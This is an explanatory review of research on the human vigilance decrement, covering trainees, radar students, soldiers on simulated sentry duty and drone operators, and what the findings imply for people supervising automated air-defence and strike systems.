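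The visits could also have served as a cue. The colonel or sergeant entered only when no signal was due and stayed until at least one had appeared, so an attentive trainee could have learned that a visit meant a signal was coming. With 27 signals and about four visits, this cue could have applied to roughly one signal in seven, so it probably explains some of the improvement but not most of it. The visitors also gave immediate feedback on misses. An officer on a real watch could not do this, because he would not know where the signals were.

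Several other changes that might have motivated the trainees did little, while rest worked well.

| What Bergum and Lehr changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Feedback on every signal, or on half of them | No reliable gain; detections still declined |
| Telling trainees their score on a short test beforehand | No reliable gain overall; detections still declined |
| Adding obviously different signals that also needed a response | No gain; detections still declined |
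| Letting trainees have a watch and know when they would finish | No gain overall; detections rose near the end |
| Two ten-minute breaks in a 90-minute watch | Detection stayed high and almost constant |

According to See, feedback normally raises detection and can make the decline shallower, even when the feedback is false, which suggests that it works mainly by motivating people. At Fort Bliss, however, the differences with feedback were in the expected direction but too small to be reliable.

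Trainees who knew the finishing time caught 18 percent more signals in the last fifth of the watch than in the fifth before it. Like the recovery in Hopstaken's experiment, this improvement suggests that they had not exhausted their capacity to attend. But they had done worse in the middle of the watch than trainees who didn't know when it would end, and the improvement only brought them up to the same level. Most military watchkeepers know when their relief is due, and this might lead them to save their effort.

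Bergum and Lehr tested four combinations of the three most effective measures (supervision, pairing and rest) over 150 minutes. Detection stayed high in all four groups, and no group did reliably better than another. It still declined slightly, and the decline was statistically significant. Every group had at least one of these measures, so the experiment doesn't show how much decline they prevented.

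Bergum and Lehr thought their data strongly supported a motivational explanation of vigilance. The results for supervision and the late improvement fit that explanation, but the results for money fit it less well, unless motivation fades about as quickly as attention does. One comparison suggests that motivation was not the trainees' main difficulty. When Bergum and Lehr replaced the lamps with a meter whose needle swung clearly to one side, detection rose from 82 percent to 95 percent, even though the trainees had nothing at stake.

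### Two watchers

Military operators often have someone beside them. In Bergum and Lehr's first experiment, some trainees watched alone for 90 minutes and others in pairs. Half of the pairs could talk about anything and received one joint score. The other pairs could talk about anything except the signals, and each member received a separate score. Trainees who watched alone caught significantly fewer signals after the first half-hour. The joint score stayed high for the full 90 minutes. But the performance of trainees with separate scores declined and was not significantly better than that of those who watched alone.

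These results are compatible, because a joint score can stay high while both people get worse. Suppose that each of two watchers catches a signal with probability *p*, and that one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's. Both miss a given signal with probability (1 − *p*)², so the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)²

If two watchers each catch 80 percent of signals early in the watch, together they catch 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. If each later catches only 60 percent, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. The pair's detection rate falls by 12 percentage points, compared with 20 for each watcher. But the pair's misses quadruple, from 4 percent to 16 percent, while each watcher's misses only double.

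Real partners are unlikely to perform independently. In two further experiments that scored each partner separately, Bergum and Lehr found correlations of 0.71 and 0.77 between partners' scores. After listening in on the booths and examining the pattern of responses, they were satisfied that partners were not tipping each other off. They suspected that partners stimulated each other by competing or simply by talking. Each correlation rests on only ten pairs, so the true values could be much lower.

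How much this reduces the benefit of a second watcher depends on what the partners share. The correlations describe scores for the whole watch. They mean that a trainee who did well usually had a partner who did well, but the two may still have missed different signals. In that case, the chance that both miss a signal rises from (1 − *p*)² to

(1 − *p*)² + *r* × *s*²

where *r* is the correlation between partners' scores and *s* is the standard deviation of scores from one person to another. Bergum and Lehr's variance table for the first experiment implies that *s* was about 20 percentage points. With *r* at 0.7, the extra term is 0.028, so the pair catches about 3 percentage points fewer signals than independent watchers would.

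The loss is much larger if partners lapse at the same moments, for instance because they are absorbed in the same conversation. If *r* instead measures how closely their hits and misses match from one signal to the next, the chance that both miss is

(1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

| | Early in the watch | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Two independent watchers | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
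| Two watchers with similar scores (*r* = 0.7) but separate lapses | 93% | 81% | 12 points |
| Two watchers who share their lapses (*r* = 0.7) | 85% | 67% | 18 points |

The Fort Bliss correlations directly support the third row. They don't establish the fourth, but partners who influence each other's overall performance probably share some lapses too, so a real pair may fall between the two rows. If partners shared lapses, the pair would lose most of its advantage and nearly all of the decline would return.

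Experiments with larger teams had similar results. In a 1964 study by Wiener, described by See, one, two or three people monitored a display for 48 minutes. Two people caught more signals than one, but three did not do significantly better than two, and both teams caught fewer than the formula for independent watchers predicts. When Wiener combined the responses of three people in separate booths, they did better than three people sitting together. Within about five minutes, every team that sat together had adopted a system in which everyone watched and one person held the switch.

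In a 2011 study by Garcia and others, also in See's review, pairs of people watched a simulated air traffic display for collision courses, separated by a divider and not communicating. The pairs found on average 25 percent more targets than people working alone. Two independent watchers who each caught 75 percent of targets would show the same gain without either becoming more attentive. Brain recordings suggested that the people in pairs were working harder, so the gain may not have come only from adding a second watcher, but they also had a higher mental workload.

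Teammates with different jobs offer less protection because they don't monitor the same things. In a naval command simulation that See describes, the members of each four-person team monitored different attributes of approaching aircraft. By about halfway through the session, the worst-performing team was sending only social text messages. If one member of an air-defence crew tracks aircraft, another handles communications and a third controls the launcher, only one of them may be watching for a mistaken classification.

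The benefit also depends on whether one supervisor can act alone, as the formula assumes. If either of two supervisors can halt an engagement, and each would wrongly halt 5 percent of valid ones, together they could halt nearly 10 percent. If they judge independently, requiring both to agree would almost eliminate these false alarms, but it would also reduce the share of mistaken engagements they stop. If each catches 80 percent of errors at first and 60 percent later, together they would stop 64 percent and then 36 percent, which is fewer than one supervisor would stop alone and a steeper decline.

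### A marksmanship experiment with Canadian soldiers

In one military experiment, having a teammate seems to have reversed the effect of time on task. Tikuisis and Keefe (2007), in *Effect of various environmental stressors on target detection, identification, and marksmanship*, had 20 rifle-trained volunteers from the Canadian forces walk on a treadmill in front of a large screen that simulated a walk through fields and a village. Every five minutes, eight enemy and four friendly figures appeared. The soldier squeezed the trigger on noticing any figure and, if it was an enemy, stepped off the treadmill and took one aimed shot. Each soldier did one two-hour session alone and another in a team of two, in varying order, and then a final session alone with a cash reward for improvement.

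When the soldiers worked alone, they took longer to engage each enemy as the session went on, averaging 4.47 seconds in the first third and 4.64 seconds afterwards. The average reached 4.92 seconds in the session with the reward. Their shooting did not become significantly more accurate. In teams, both engagement times and accuracy fell. Tikuisis and Keefe thought the partners were competing and had sacrificed accuracy for speed.

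This slowing differs from the usual vigilance decrement. The soldiers who worked alone still detected about 96 percent of the figures in the later part of the session, generally within about a second. They took longer to identify the target and aim after detecting it, and Tikuisis and Keefe thought they were deliberately taking more care. The soldiers were also much busier than a typical watchkeeper, because more than two figures appeared each minute and the task kept them walking.

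Tikuisis and Keefe's scoring of the teams could have produced some of the reversal. They recorded the first shot, whichever partner fired it, and the faster of two people's times will on average be shorter than either person's own time, even if neither is hurrying. They compared the teams with the individual results of whichever partner had shot more accurately in the same conditions. That is a high standard, because the better of two scores is often partly luck and may not be repeated. Competition could still have made the partners faster and less careful, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effects of the scoring.

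The money had no clear effect on detection or accuracy. Tikuisis and Keefe took this as a sign that the soldiers were already trying their hardest in the simulator. That may be true, but soldiers who already detect 96 percent of targets have little room to improve. The paid session always came last, so the order of the sessions could have hidden an effect of the money. Tikuisis and Keefe also cautioned that the soldiers were never in danger.

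### From small rewards to lethal stakes

No ethical experiment can make a volunteer's lapse fatal, so claims about lethal stakes have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Explanations of the decrement differ on whether higher stakes would reduce or worsen it. Under the opportunity-cost model, higher stakes should hold attention better. An operator's stake also resembles Esterman's looming loss more than a series of 25-cent penalties, because a missed error can kill someone as easily in the last minute of a watch as in the first.

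Resource theory gives less reason to expect motivation to prevent the decline. Esterman and colleagues point out that if motivation makes people use their attentional resources more intensively, those resources could run out sooner. Their results with practised volunteers count against this over ten minutes, but an operator might be able to sustain an intense effort for ten minutes and not for three hours. They also note that arousal has worsened the decrement in some circumstances. A frightened operator might therefore decline faster than a calm one, despite caring more about the outcome.

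A more general difficulty is that military stakes, though real, almost never materialize during a watch. Esterman's volunteers could count on the decisive mountain appearing within minutes. Suppose an automated weapon makes one lethal error in every 500 four-hour watches. The chance that the error falls in any particular ten minutes is 1 in 12,000. A supervisor who multiplied stakes by probabilities would need about $216,000 at stake to be as motivated as by $18 that was certain to be at stake. A human life is easily worth that much, so on this calculation the supervisor should remain attentive.

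People's attention probably doesn't follow such a calculation. Over hundreds of quiet watches, a supervisor's mind will wander many times, almost always without consequence, and each harmless lapse makes inattention seem safer. Supervisors can be taught otherwise, but that training has to compete with their daily experience.

This may be why visits from a sergeant helped the trainees at Fort Bliss for longer than money did. Missing a signal during a visit had an immediate and personal consequence, and another visit could come at any time. If so, an operator's motivation depends less on how terrible a miss would be than on how soon and how reliably somebody would notice it. A unit could plant test signals during quiet watches and discuss the misses afterwards. Supervisors would then have a reason to watch even without a real disaster, although operators might come to treat any strange event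 as a test.

Higher stakes can also change what a supervisor does after noticing a possible error. A false alarm in a laboratory task usually has minor consequences, but halting an air-defence engagement can let through a real missile that kills the people the system protects. Failing to halt a mistaken attack can also be fatal, so raising the stakes doesn't clearly favour intervention. An operator who has seen the system make hundreds of correct classifications might respond to the added pressure by demanding stronger evidence before overruling it. That operator would then stop fewer mistaken attacks despite watching more closely.

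## Whether richer displays and real decisions prevent the decline

The only task of the trainees at Fort Bliss was to press a key when a lamp failed to light. An air-defence operator watches many aircraft at once, each with its own label, and has to decide what to do about any that look wrong. Critics of the laboratory research expect the richer display and the decisions to keep operators alert.

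### Adams's air-defence display

*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) summarizes experiments at the University of Illinois, funded by the US Air Force, that varied the display and the decisions separately. Adams modelled the tasks on newer computerized systems, in which symbols stayed on the screen for several seconds or until someone dealt with them.

In the first experiment, 24 volunteers spent three hours watching six symbols move slowly across a round screen. Each symbol stood for an aircraft and carried a number and the letter G. Occasionally a G changed to an F for 20 seconds. Half of the volunteers only had to report the change by keying in F and the aircraft's number. The others also had to judge whether the aircraft was above or below the middle of the screen and whether its number was odd or even, and answer by pressing one of four buttons. Each person did one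 session with a change every minute on average and another with a change every five minutes.

Detection never fell below 96 percent in any condition and showed no trend over the watch, so Adams measured how long people took to press the first button. Over the three hours, people who only reported the change became slower, while those who also made a decision did not. In a second experiment, 60 volunteers watched either 6 or 36 symbols. The 36-symbol display made people slower throughout, but again only those without a decision became reliably slower as the watch went on. Adams also cites a 1962 experiment by Monty that confirmed the effect of decisions.

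Across the programme, Adams found that responses never slowed by more than two seconds over a watch, and the slowing was nearly always under one second. He concluded that the vigilance decrement was no serious threat to most systems with displays of this kind. He thought real operators' performance was unlikely to decline at all, because military and industrial monitoring often involves decisions.

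On this evidence, making a decision helped but adding symbols did not. Adams explained the benefit with the arousal hypothesis, according to which people stay alert only while something keeps stimulating the brainstem network that activates the rest of the brain. He suggested that making a decision provides that stimulation.

The timing method may be a simpler explanation for the result. The timer stopped at the first button press, so if people pressed the decision button first, their times included the time they took to decide. In that case, they may have become quicker at deciding, which would hide that they had become slower at noticing. Deciding whether an aircraft's number was odd was also trivial and had no consequences, so the experiments show little about decisions that could lead to deaths.

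### What did not remove the slowing

Adams then tested whether other kinds of mental work would have the same effect. Volunteers watched four small number displays for two and a half hours and pressed a button whenever one of them showed a new number. Half of them then had to enter that display's previous number, which meant keeping four numbers in mind throughout. Both groups slowed by a similar amount.

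This result counts against the arousal hypothesis. The memory task kept people constantly busy, whereas some people in the earlier experiments made a decision only once every five minutes. If mental activity keeps people alert, the memory task should have worked at least as well. Making people move their heads and eyes more didn't help either, and Adams eventually became quite cautious about the hypothesis.

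Practice did not remove the slowing. Twelve people watched the six-symbol display for three hours a day on nine consecutive days, and once more after a week's rest. They slowed down during sessions but did not get worse from one day to the next. Another twelve people did the same with the crowded display. They became faster over roughly the first seven sessions but still slowed down during the session on most days.

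Feedback had a similar effect. After each response, Adams and his colleagues told 15 people how it compared with their best average so far. These people became faster than the others and stayed faster for two further sessions without feedback, but they too slowed within every session. This experiment and the one with repeated sessions on the crowded display are both on See's list of those in which watching many sources reduced or eliminated the decline, but Adams reported that the decline persisted in both.

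The averages also hide differences between symbols. In the first experiment, people were slower to notice a change in a symbol that stood apart from the others, and this delay grew during the watch. They seemed to be attending to the cluster and neglecting the outlier. Adams and his colleagues found slower responses to isolated symbols in two more experiments. When they spaced three displays evenly, performance declined no more on one display than on the others. Aircraft on an air-defence display are rarely spaced so evenly, and one far from the main traffic may be the one that a weapon system misjudges.

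### The Federal Aviation Administration's radar simulations

Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied this question in the 1970s because they expected automation to reduce air traffic controllers' work to monitoring. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* describes how 48 male students watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Twenty times an hour, an aircraft's altitude reading changed to 999 and stayed there for up to a minute.

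The students missed only one of the 1,920 signals. On average they took 2.5 seconds to respond with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the students with 16 aircraft slowed down during the watch. Each student's longest delay averaged about 17 seconds in the first half-hour and 23 seconds in the last, while the shortest delays did not change reliably. This suggests occasional lapses of attention, since a general loss of speed would have lengthened the short delays too.

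The FAA researchers compared their results with a 1966 study by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein, in which people had to notice when a symbol appeared on or vanished from the screen. With 32 symbols and 36 signals an hour, the average delay grew from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. Roughly doubling the rate of signals removed the decline. Adams had used slightly more symbols and only 12 signals an hour, and his volunteers slowed by about one second.

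The researchers had no ready explanation for this difference. Memory may account for part of it, since noticing a vanished symbol requires remembering what was there, whereas an F among Gs is visible without remembering anything. But 999 in an altitude reading is also visible without memory, and students watching 16 aircraft still slowed down. The 20-second limit on Adams's signals doesn't explain the difference either, because a delay of 23 seconds would have counted as a miss, and his volunteers missed hardly any signals.

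### When the signal is harder to see

Thackray and Touchstone's *Visual Search Performance During Simulated Radar Observation With and Without a Sweepline* (1979) used a less obvious signal. Twenty-eight students watched 16 aircraft for any altitude above 55,000 feet or below 15,000 feet, so they had to read each number and check it against the limits. The average delay was 12.1 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds in two earlier experiments with the 999 signal. The students missed 6 of 560 signals in the first hour and 16 of 560 in the second.

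The timing differs from the classic curve, in which most of the loss occurs within about half an hour. Here, as in the two experiments with 999, performance held steady or improved for the first hour and declined in the second, so a one-hour experiment would have shown no decline.

In Thackray and Touchstone (1988), *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, 48 students watched for an easy signal and a difficult one during the same two hours. The easy signal was three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude. The difficult one was a pair of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. After spotting a pair, the student had to decide whether the two were heading towards each other and, if so, give one of them a new altitude. Each signal lasted up to 90 seconds.

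Students never missed the Xs and did not become slower to notice them. Their average delay in noticing the pairs rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half-hour to 28.8 seconds in the last, and they missed 4 percent of the pairs in the first hour and 13 percent in the second.

The difficult signal, two matching altitudes on the same path, required far more checking than an X, which a student could find by looking at 16 labels. Each of the two paths had eight aircraft and therefore 28 possible pairs, or 56 altogether. The student had to remember one altitude while looking for a match, because neither label looked wrong by itself.

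Having to make a decision did not prevent this decline, even though pairs appeared 12 times an hour, the same rate as the signals in Adams's second experiment. Students became worse at finding pairs but not at judging whether a pair was in conflict. They took about six seconds to decide, both early and late in the watch, and were rarely wrong.

Responses to the 999, which was as obvious as the X, had slowed on an equally crowded screen, so the X result does not show that obvious signals are immune to the decline. Only three Xs appeared in each half-hour, which makes a small slowdown hard to detect, and students who were reading every altitude in search of pairs would have come across the Xs anyway.

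Thackray and Touchstone's video recordings suggest that students looked at the pairs they missed without recognizing them. In 97 percent of the 40 misses that could be scored, the student's eyes were open and scanning the screen the whole time. Similarly, in the researchers' 1979 experiment, students' eyes moved about as often before their slowest detections as before their fastest. An officer who checks that an operator is awake and facing the console would therefore not notice the problem.

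In *Maintaining Vigilance on a Simulated ATC Monitoring Task Across Repeated Sessions* (1994), Schroeder, Touchstone and colleagues had 20 students do a version of this task on three days. An alarm sounded if a student did not report a matching pair within 26 seconds. Students improved from the first day to the third, but on every day more pairs triggered the alarm in the last half-hour than in any earlier one. When students reported a pair before the alarm, they took about 13 seconds in both the first and second hours. Schroeder and colleagues therefore attributed the decline to lapses rather than a general slowing, which should have lengthened those times too.

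The students also had to report small triangles representing unidentified aircraft. Over the three days they missed 22 of the 240 near the edges of the screen and 5 of the 240 nearer the centre. They became much faster at finding the central triangles after the first day but improved little at the edges. As with Adams's isolated symbols, a rich display had more areas that people could neglect.

All of these FAA volunteers were students with no training in air traffic control, and working controllers might scan the screen more effectively. Still, the results show that a richer display does not always prevent the decline by itself, though detection can hold steady when signals are easy to see and few items compete for attention.

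### Natural scenes and network traffic

Head and Helton (2012), in *Natural scene stimuli and lapses of sustained attention*, found a decline even though they used realistic pictures of forest and urban scenes and never repeated one. The 28 volunteers said that the task was demanding and that they were actively engaged. But the result is weak evidence about realistic work, because the volunteers still sorted a series of unrelated items, with nothing to follow up and no situation to understand.

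A simulated cyber-defence task came closer to a real job. Network defenders check traffic that software has flagged as suspicious, most of which is harmless. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested 24 people from an Air Force base and the surrounding area for 40 minutes. The screen showed two columns of six internet addresses, each with a port number. A new row appeared at the top 8 or 16 times a minute and pushed the others down. People had to press a key within three seconds if either new entry exactly matched one already in its column.

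Participants detected about 80 percent of signals in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69 percent in the last. Detection averaged 89 percent at the slower rate and 66 percent at the faster one. Sawyer and colleagues suggested that participants made an effort because they were well paid and believed the task mattered to the Air Force, but could not sustain it for the full 40 minutes.

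That explanation is plausible, but the late drop rests on few observations. Each combination of speed and signal frequency had only six people. In the slow condition with rare signals, those six faced a total of 24 signals per period, so the fall from 96 percent to 75 percent amounts to five more missed signals. The group with frequent signals at the faster rate did not decline. The decline was reliable across all groups combined, but the experiment can't show which combinations are safe from it.

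### What separates the results

Setting the experiments side by side shows how many things differed between them.

| Experiment | Time to respond | Signal | Items on screen | Decision afterwards | Change during the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, report only | 20 s | One letter changes | 6 or 36 | No | Slower, usually by less than 1 s |
| Adams, with decision | 20 s | One letter changes | 6 or 36 | Yes | No reliable slowing |
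| FAA, 1977 | 60 s | Altitude reads 999 | 4 or 8 | No | None |
| FAA, 1977 | 60 s | Altitude reads 999 | 16 | No | Slower, with longer lapses |
| FAA, 1979 | 60 s | Altitude outside set limits | 16 | No | Slower, more misses |
| FAA, 1988 | 90 s | Xs replace altitude | 16 | No | None |
| FAA, 1988 | 90 s | Two altitudes match | 16 | Yes | 9 s slower, misses up from 4% to 13% |
| Sawyer and colleagues | 3 s | Two addresses match | 12 | No | Detection down from 80% to 69% |

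Whether a lapse of attention appears as a miss or a delay depends largely on how long the signal lasts. If someone's attention lapses for five seconds, a half-second signal during the lapse will probably be gone before they recover, while a 20-second signal will still be there. In a 1970 experiment that See describes, people caught fewer than 25 percent of signals lasting half a second and nearly all of those lasting four seconds. Adams's volunteers could therefore have lapsed and still detected nearly every signal, because they had time to recover.

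The three-second limit in the cyber-defence task had the opposite effect. If someone responded correctly after four seconds, the response counted as a false alarm and the signal counted as a miss. False alarms were too rare for late responses to explain most of the misses, but late responses could explain many of the additional misses in the last ten minutes. Some of that decline may therefore be the same kind of slowing that Adams considered harmless.

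How conspicuous the signal is seems to matter more for whether performance declines at all. The 1988 and 1994 experiments give the best evidence, because the same students, on the same watch, got worse at finding matching altitudes but not at finding Xs. People can't detect matching altitudes or matching addresses by looking at one item at a time. This fits Parasuraman's view that sensitivity is more likely to decline when a task loads memory, although the FAA screens changed too slowly to meet his other condition, a rapid series of events.

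Crowding probably makes such signals even harder to detect. With two flight paths, doubling the number of aircraft from 8 to 16 raises the number of possible pairs from 12 to 56. In an earlier experiment that Thackray and Touchstone cite, students missed more pairs as the watch went on with 16 aircraft but not with 8. The evidence on crowding is mixed for signals visible in a single item, since Adams's volunteers slowed by similar amounts with 6 symbols and with 36.

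The case for decisions as a general remedy is the weakest. Making decisions prevented slowing when the signal was a changed letter but not when it was a matching pair. A decision that follows detection can only help by making someone more alert for later signals, and that may not be enough if those signals are hard to find.

See concluded that no one could predict whether making a task more complex would worsen, reduce or remove the decline. These experiments support a rough prediction about at least one kind of complexity. A decline is more likely if an air-defence operator can discover a classification error only by comparing the track's speed and height with a flight plan than if the console marks doubtful classifications with a warning beside the track. The first task resembles the search for matching altitudes, and the second resembles the students' search for Xs.

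Even the reassuring results are hard to apply to people who supervise weapon systems, because signals were much more frequent in the experiments. Adams's and the FAA's volunteers saw at least 12 signals an hour. A supervisor whose weapon system makes an error once in several months would have to make decisions about errors far less often. Approving routine engagements might keep that supervisor alert, but none of these experiments tested whether making decisions about harmless events helps people notice dangerous ones.

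### When one second matters

Adams called the slowing trivial because most of the systems he had in mind could tolerate a short delay. Two airliners flying directly towards each other, each at 450 knots, close the distance between them by about 460 metres every second. If they are 100 kilometres apart when the conflict appears, the controller has more than three and a half minutes before they meet, and noticing it one second later makes almost no difference.

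Other systems allow less time for a response. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* gives the example of the 1999 Paddington rail disaster in Britain, in which a slow response to a stop signal let a train run another 600 metres, into the path of an oncoming train. The example doesn't establish that time on task caused the delay, but it shows that detecting a signal late can be of little use.

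A person supervising a weapon succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time available

If an operator has 20 seconds between a mistaken classification and a launch, and needs six seconds to decide, as the FAA's students did, and one to press the stop button, that leaves 13 seconds to notice the error. The students watching 16 aircraft for the number 999 usually noticed it within that time, but even in the first half-hour their longest delays averaged about 17 seconds, so some of their interventions would have come too late even before any decline began.

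An average detection time can also hide detections that come close to the deadline. A hypothetical operator might notice most errors after 4 seconds but lapse on some and notice those after 14.

| | Early in the watch | Late in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed after 4 seconds | 90% | 80% |
| Noticed after 14 seconds | 10% | 20% |
| Average delay | 5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Too late, with 60 seconds to notice | 0% | 0% |
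| Too late, with 10 seconds to notice | 10% | 20% |

The average response time grows by only one second, which makes no difference when operators have a minute to respond. When they have ten seconds, the number of errors that go through doubles. If every response had slowed by one second, no more of them would have missed the ten-second limit than before. The FAA's results look more like a growth in lapses than a uniform slowing, so an average slowing of one second could be a serious warning sign in a fast weapon system. To judge the danger, a designer would need to know what share of detections miss that system's deadline at the start and end of a watch.

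## Soldiers and drone operators on simulated watches

In a series of US Army experiments, soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty had six seconds to notice each target, pick up a rifle and shoot it, whereas the students at the FAA's radar screens had a minute or more to report each signal. Like the students, the soldiers became slower to notice targets, but they hit about as many at the end as at the beginning.

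### Three hours of sentry duty

The experiments took place at the US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine in Natick, Massachusetts, where researchers adapted the Weaponeer, a simulator the Army uses for basic rifle training. It has a modified M16 rifle with realistic recoil, and soldiers' scores on it predict their scores with live ammunition.

In *Antihistamines and Sentry Duty* (Johnson and McMenemy, 1989), 12 male soldiers each stood watch on four mornings. They took a different antihistamine on each of two mornings, a placebo on another and nothing on the fourth. On each watch, the soldier stood in a firing position for three hours, wearing a helmet and battle dress, and watched a simulator's target scene. A human silhouette appeared 12 times every half-hour at a simulated distance of 250 metres, with gaps of 45 seconds to ten minutes. The soldier pressed a key on seeing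 it, then lifted the rifle, aimed and fired.

| Half-hour of the watch | Average time to detect a target |
|---|---|
| First | 1.11 s |
| Second | 1.26 s |
| Third | 1.32 s |
| Fourth | 1.34 s |
| Fifth | 1.36 s |
| Sixth | 1.49 s |

Detection times rose by about a third over the watch. About 40 percent of the increase came between the first and second half-hours, which fits the classic timing of the vigilance decrement. But another third of it came in the last half-hour, long after performance in laboratory studies has usually levelled off. The soldiers had been on their feet for two and a half hours by then, so physical tiredness may have added to the effect of keeping watch.

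These averages include the mornings when the soldiers took diphenhydramine, a common antihistamine that makes people drowsy. The drug slowed them throughout the watch, but Johnson and McMenemy found no sign that it changed how fast they declined. A standard dose added about 0.41 seconds to the average detection time compared with taking nothing, which is close to the 0.38 seconds added by three hours of watching.

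The drug also reduced the soldiers' hits from 9.8 to 8.5 out of 12 targets in each half-hour, but time on task had no reliable effect on hits. Since the experiment detected a loss of about one hit in 12 from the drug, it would probably have detected a similar loss over time. Although they slowed by 0.4 seconds, the soldiers evidently still had enough of their six seconds to aim and fire.

The steady hits also suggest that the soldiers were not having long lapses more often as the watch went on. If the average had risen because a few targets went unnoticed for four or five seconds, the soldiers would have had too little time to shoot those targets and would have hit fewer. Among the FAA's students, by contrast, the longest delays grew the most. But Johnson and McMenemy published only averages, so shorter lapses could still account for some of the soldiers' slowing.

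The loss was small in practice, since an attacker running at five metres a second would gain about two metres from it. The soldiers had nothing to fear from a slow response. They could also see whether each shot hit, because the target fell if it did, and a sentry on a quiet post rarely gets such feedback.

### Friends, foes and a vibrating pager

In that experiment every silhouette was an enemy. *Effects of Intermittent Stimuli on Marksmanship and Vigilance During Simulated Sentry Duty* (McBride, Johnson and colleagues, 2001) describes a later version in which soldiers had to tell friends from enemies. Eleven soldiers, ten men and one woman, trained for five days until they could shoot consistently at marksman standard, then stood six three-hour watches on separate days. Targets appeared at the same rate as before, but half were friendly, each marked by a small red light beside it that went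 out after one second.

The soldiers detected between 94 and 96 percent of targets in every session, and their detection rate, shooting and ability to tell friends from foes did not get worse during the watch. In the sessions without extra stimulation, however, they again became slower to press the key. McBride and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which eight soldiers also slowed clearly after an hour without losing accuracy with the rifle.

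The steady results for friends and foes are encouraging because the red light was so brief. A soldier whose attention wandered for more than a second could miss it and mistake a friend for an enemy. If such lapses had become much more common, the soldiers should have shot more friends.

But the scoring favoured inattentive soldiers, because it counted any friendly target they did not shoot as correctly identified, even if they had failed to notice it or had run out of time. The same lapse by a supervisor on the loop would get the friendly target killed.

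McBride and colleagues mainly tested whether a mild stimulus would keep the soldiers alert. In some sessions a pager on the soldier's belt vibrated for 30 seconds at a time, and in others a tube delivered a faint smell of peppermint. Sometimes the experimenter controlled the stimulus and sometimes the soldier did. Detection times rose significantly between the first and last half-hours in the peppermint sessions and in the sessions with no stimulus, but not in the vibration sessions. Soldiers who set off the pager more often slowed down less, but there were only 11 soldiers, and the more alert ones may simply have remembered to press the button.

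Vibration did not make the soldiers faster on average over the whole watch. If their times rose less but averaged the same, they must have started more slowly and finished faster, so the pager may have distracted them early on, when they didn't need it.

Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011), in *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, found no significant benefit from vibration when they tested 98 people one at a time in a quiet room at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The participants watched or listened for signals of a different length from the rest, much as volunteers do in classic laboratory tasks, and did not control a drone. Performance declined in every condition, and a rest break helped more clearly than vibration did. The vibrations lasted only a fifth of a second, which may have been too brief to rouse anyone. The benefit in the much smaller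 group of soldiers may also have been due to chance.

Caffeine had a clearer effect on sentries. McBride and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Johnson and Merullo in which 200 milligrams, roughly two cups of coffee, markedly shortened detection times on the three-hour watch. In a later experiment, caffeine also reduced errors in telling friend from foe. Some of the delay on these watches therefore seems to come from low alertness, which is easy to treat.

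McBride's soldiers had to go without caffeine for 12 hours before each session. Regular coffee drinkers may have been less alert than they would be on an ordinary watch, so the experiment could have exaggerated how much they would slow down on real duty.

### Supervising several drones

A sentry watches one scene for one kind of event, but a drone operator may have to watch for threats while reading messages, checking the aircraft's condition and studying images. In a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues, people's detection of threat warnings declined during a simulated drone mission that lasted only about 32 minutes. In a 2007 follow-up by Parsons and others, people could destroy each threat they detected by clicking the mouse, and the decline disappeared.

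The follow-up supports Adams's idea that having to act on a signal keeps people alert. It is inconsistent with the FAA's finding that students got worse at spotting matching altitudes even though they had to resolve the conflicts they found. Destroying a threat may be more engaging than changing an altitude, or the threats may have been easier to find.

Researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried a longer mission with more to do. Their participants were 131 psychology students who took part for course credit. Each trained for about an hour and then supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The smaller tasks included answering messages and clicking on unidentified aircraft. In the two most important tasks, the students used images from the drones to count green diamonds among other green shapes and to decide whether to authorize a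 strike.

For the strike decision, software marked which tanks in a photograph it had identified as hostile. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in proportions and gun barrel length. The student had 20 seconds to open the image, check the marks and accept or reject the software's recommendation. The software was right 86.7 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent of the time for the rest.

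The table shows how much the accuracy of strike decisions changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 is a large one.

| Minutes into the mission | Software right 86.7% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
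| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy held up for about 45 minutes, stayed below its starting level for the next hour and then recovered completely. The students could see from the drones' progress on a map that the mission was nearly over, so they probably made a final effort, like the trainees at Fort Bliss who knew when their watch would end. If so, they had not lost the ability to tell the tanks apart.

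Some of the variation in scores may have come from the images. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine strike decisions, so a few difficult photographs could have lowered everyone's score. Both groups did equally badly between minutes 75 and 90, as would be expected if those photographs were hard. On the diamond task, both groups also did poorly in the same two periods during the first hour, and accuracy then largely recovered. The longer decline with unreliable software is harder to explain this way, but the individual figures don't show precisely when attention failed.

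The students also accepted the software's strike recommendations less and less often, especially if they had the less reliable version. At first they accepted more recommendations than its accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted too few. The researchers had expected the opposite, because tired people often save effort by relying more on automation. They suggested that the students had come to see checking the software's advice as an extra chore and had started to ignore the advice.

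Learning could explain part of the change, since a student who discovers that the software is wrong four times in ten has good reason to trust it less. But students with the better software also became less willing to accept its advice, although it was right nearly seven times in eight. A tired supervisor may therefore block justified attacks as well as let mistaken ones through.

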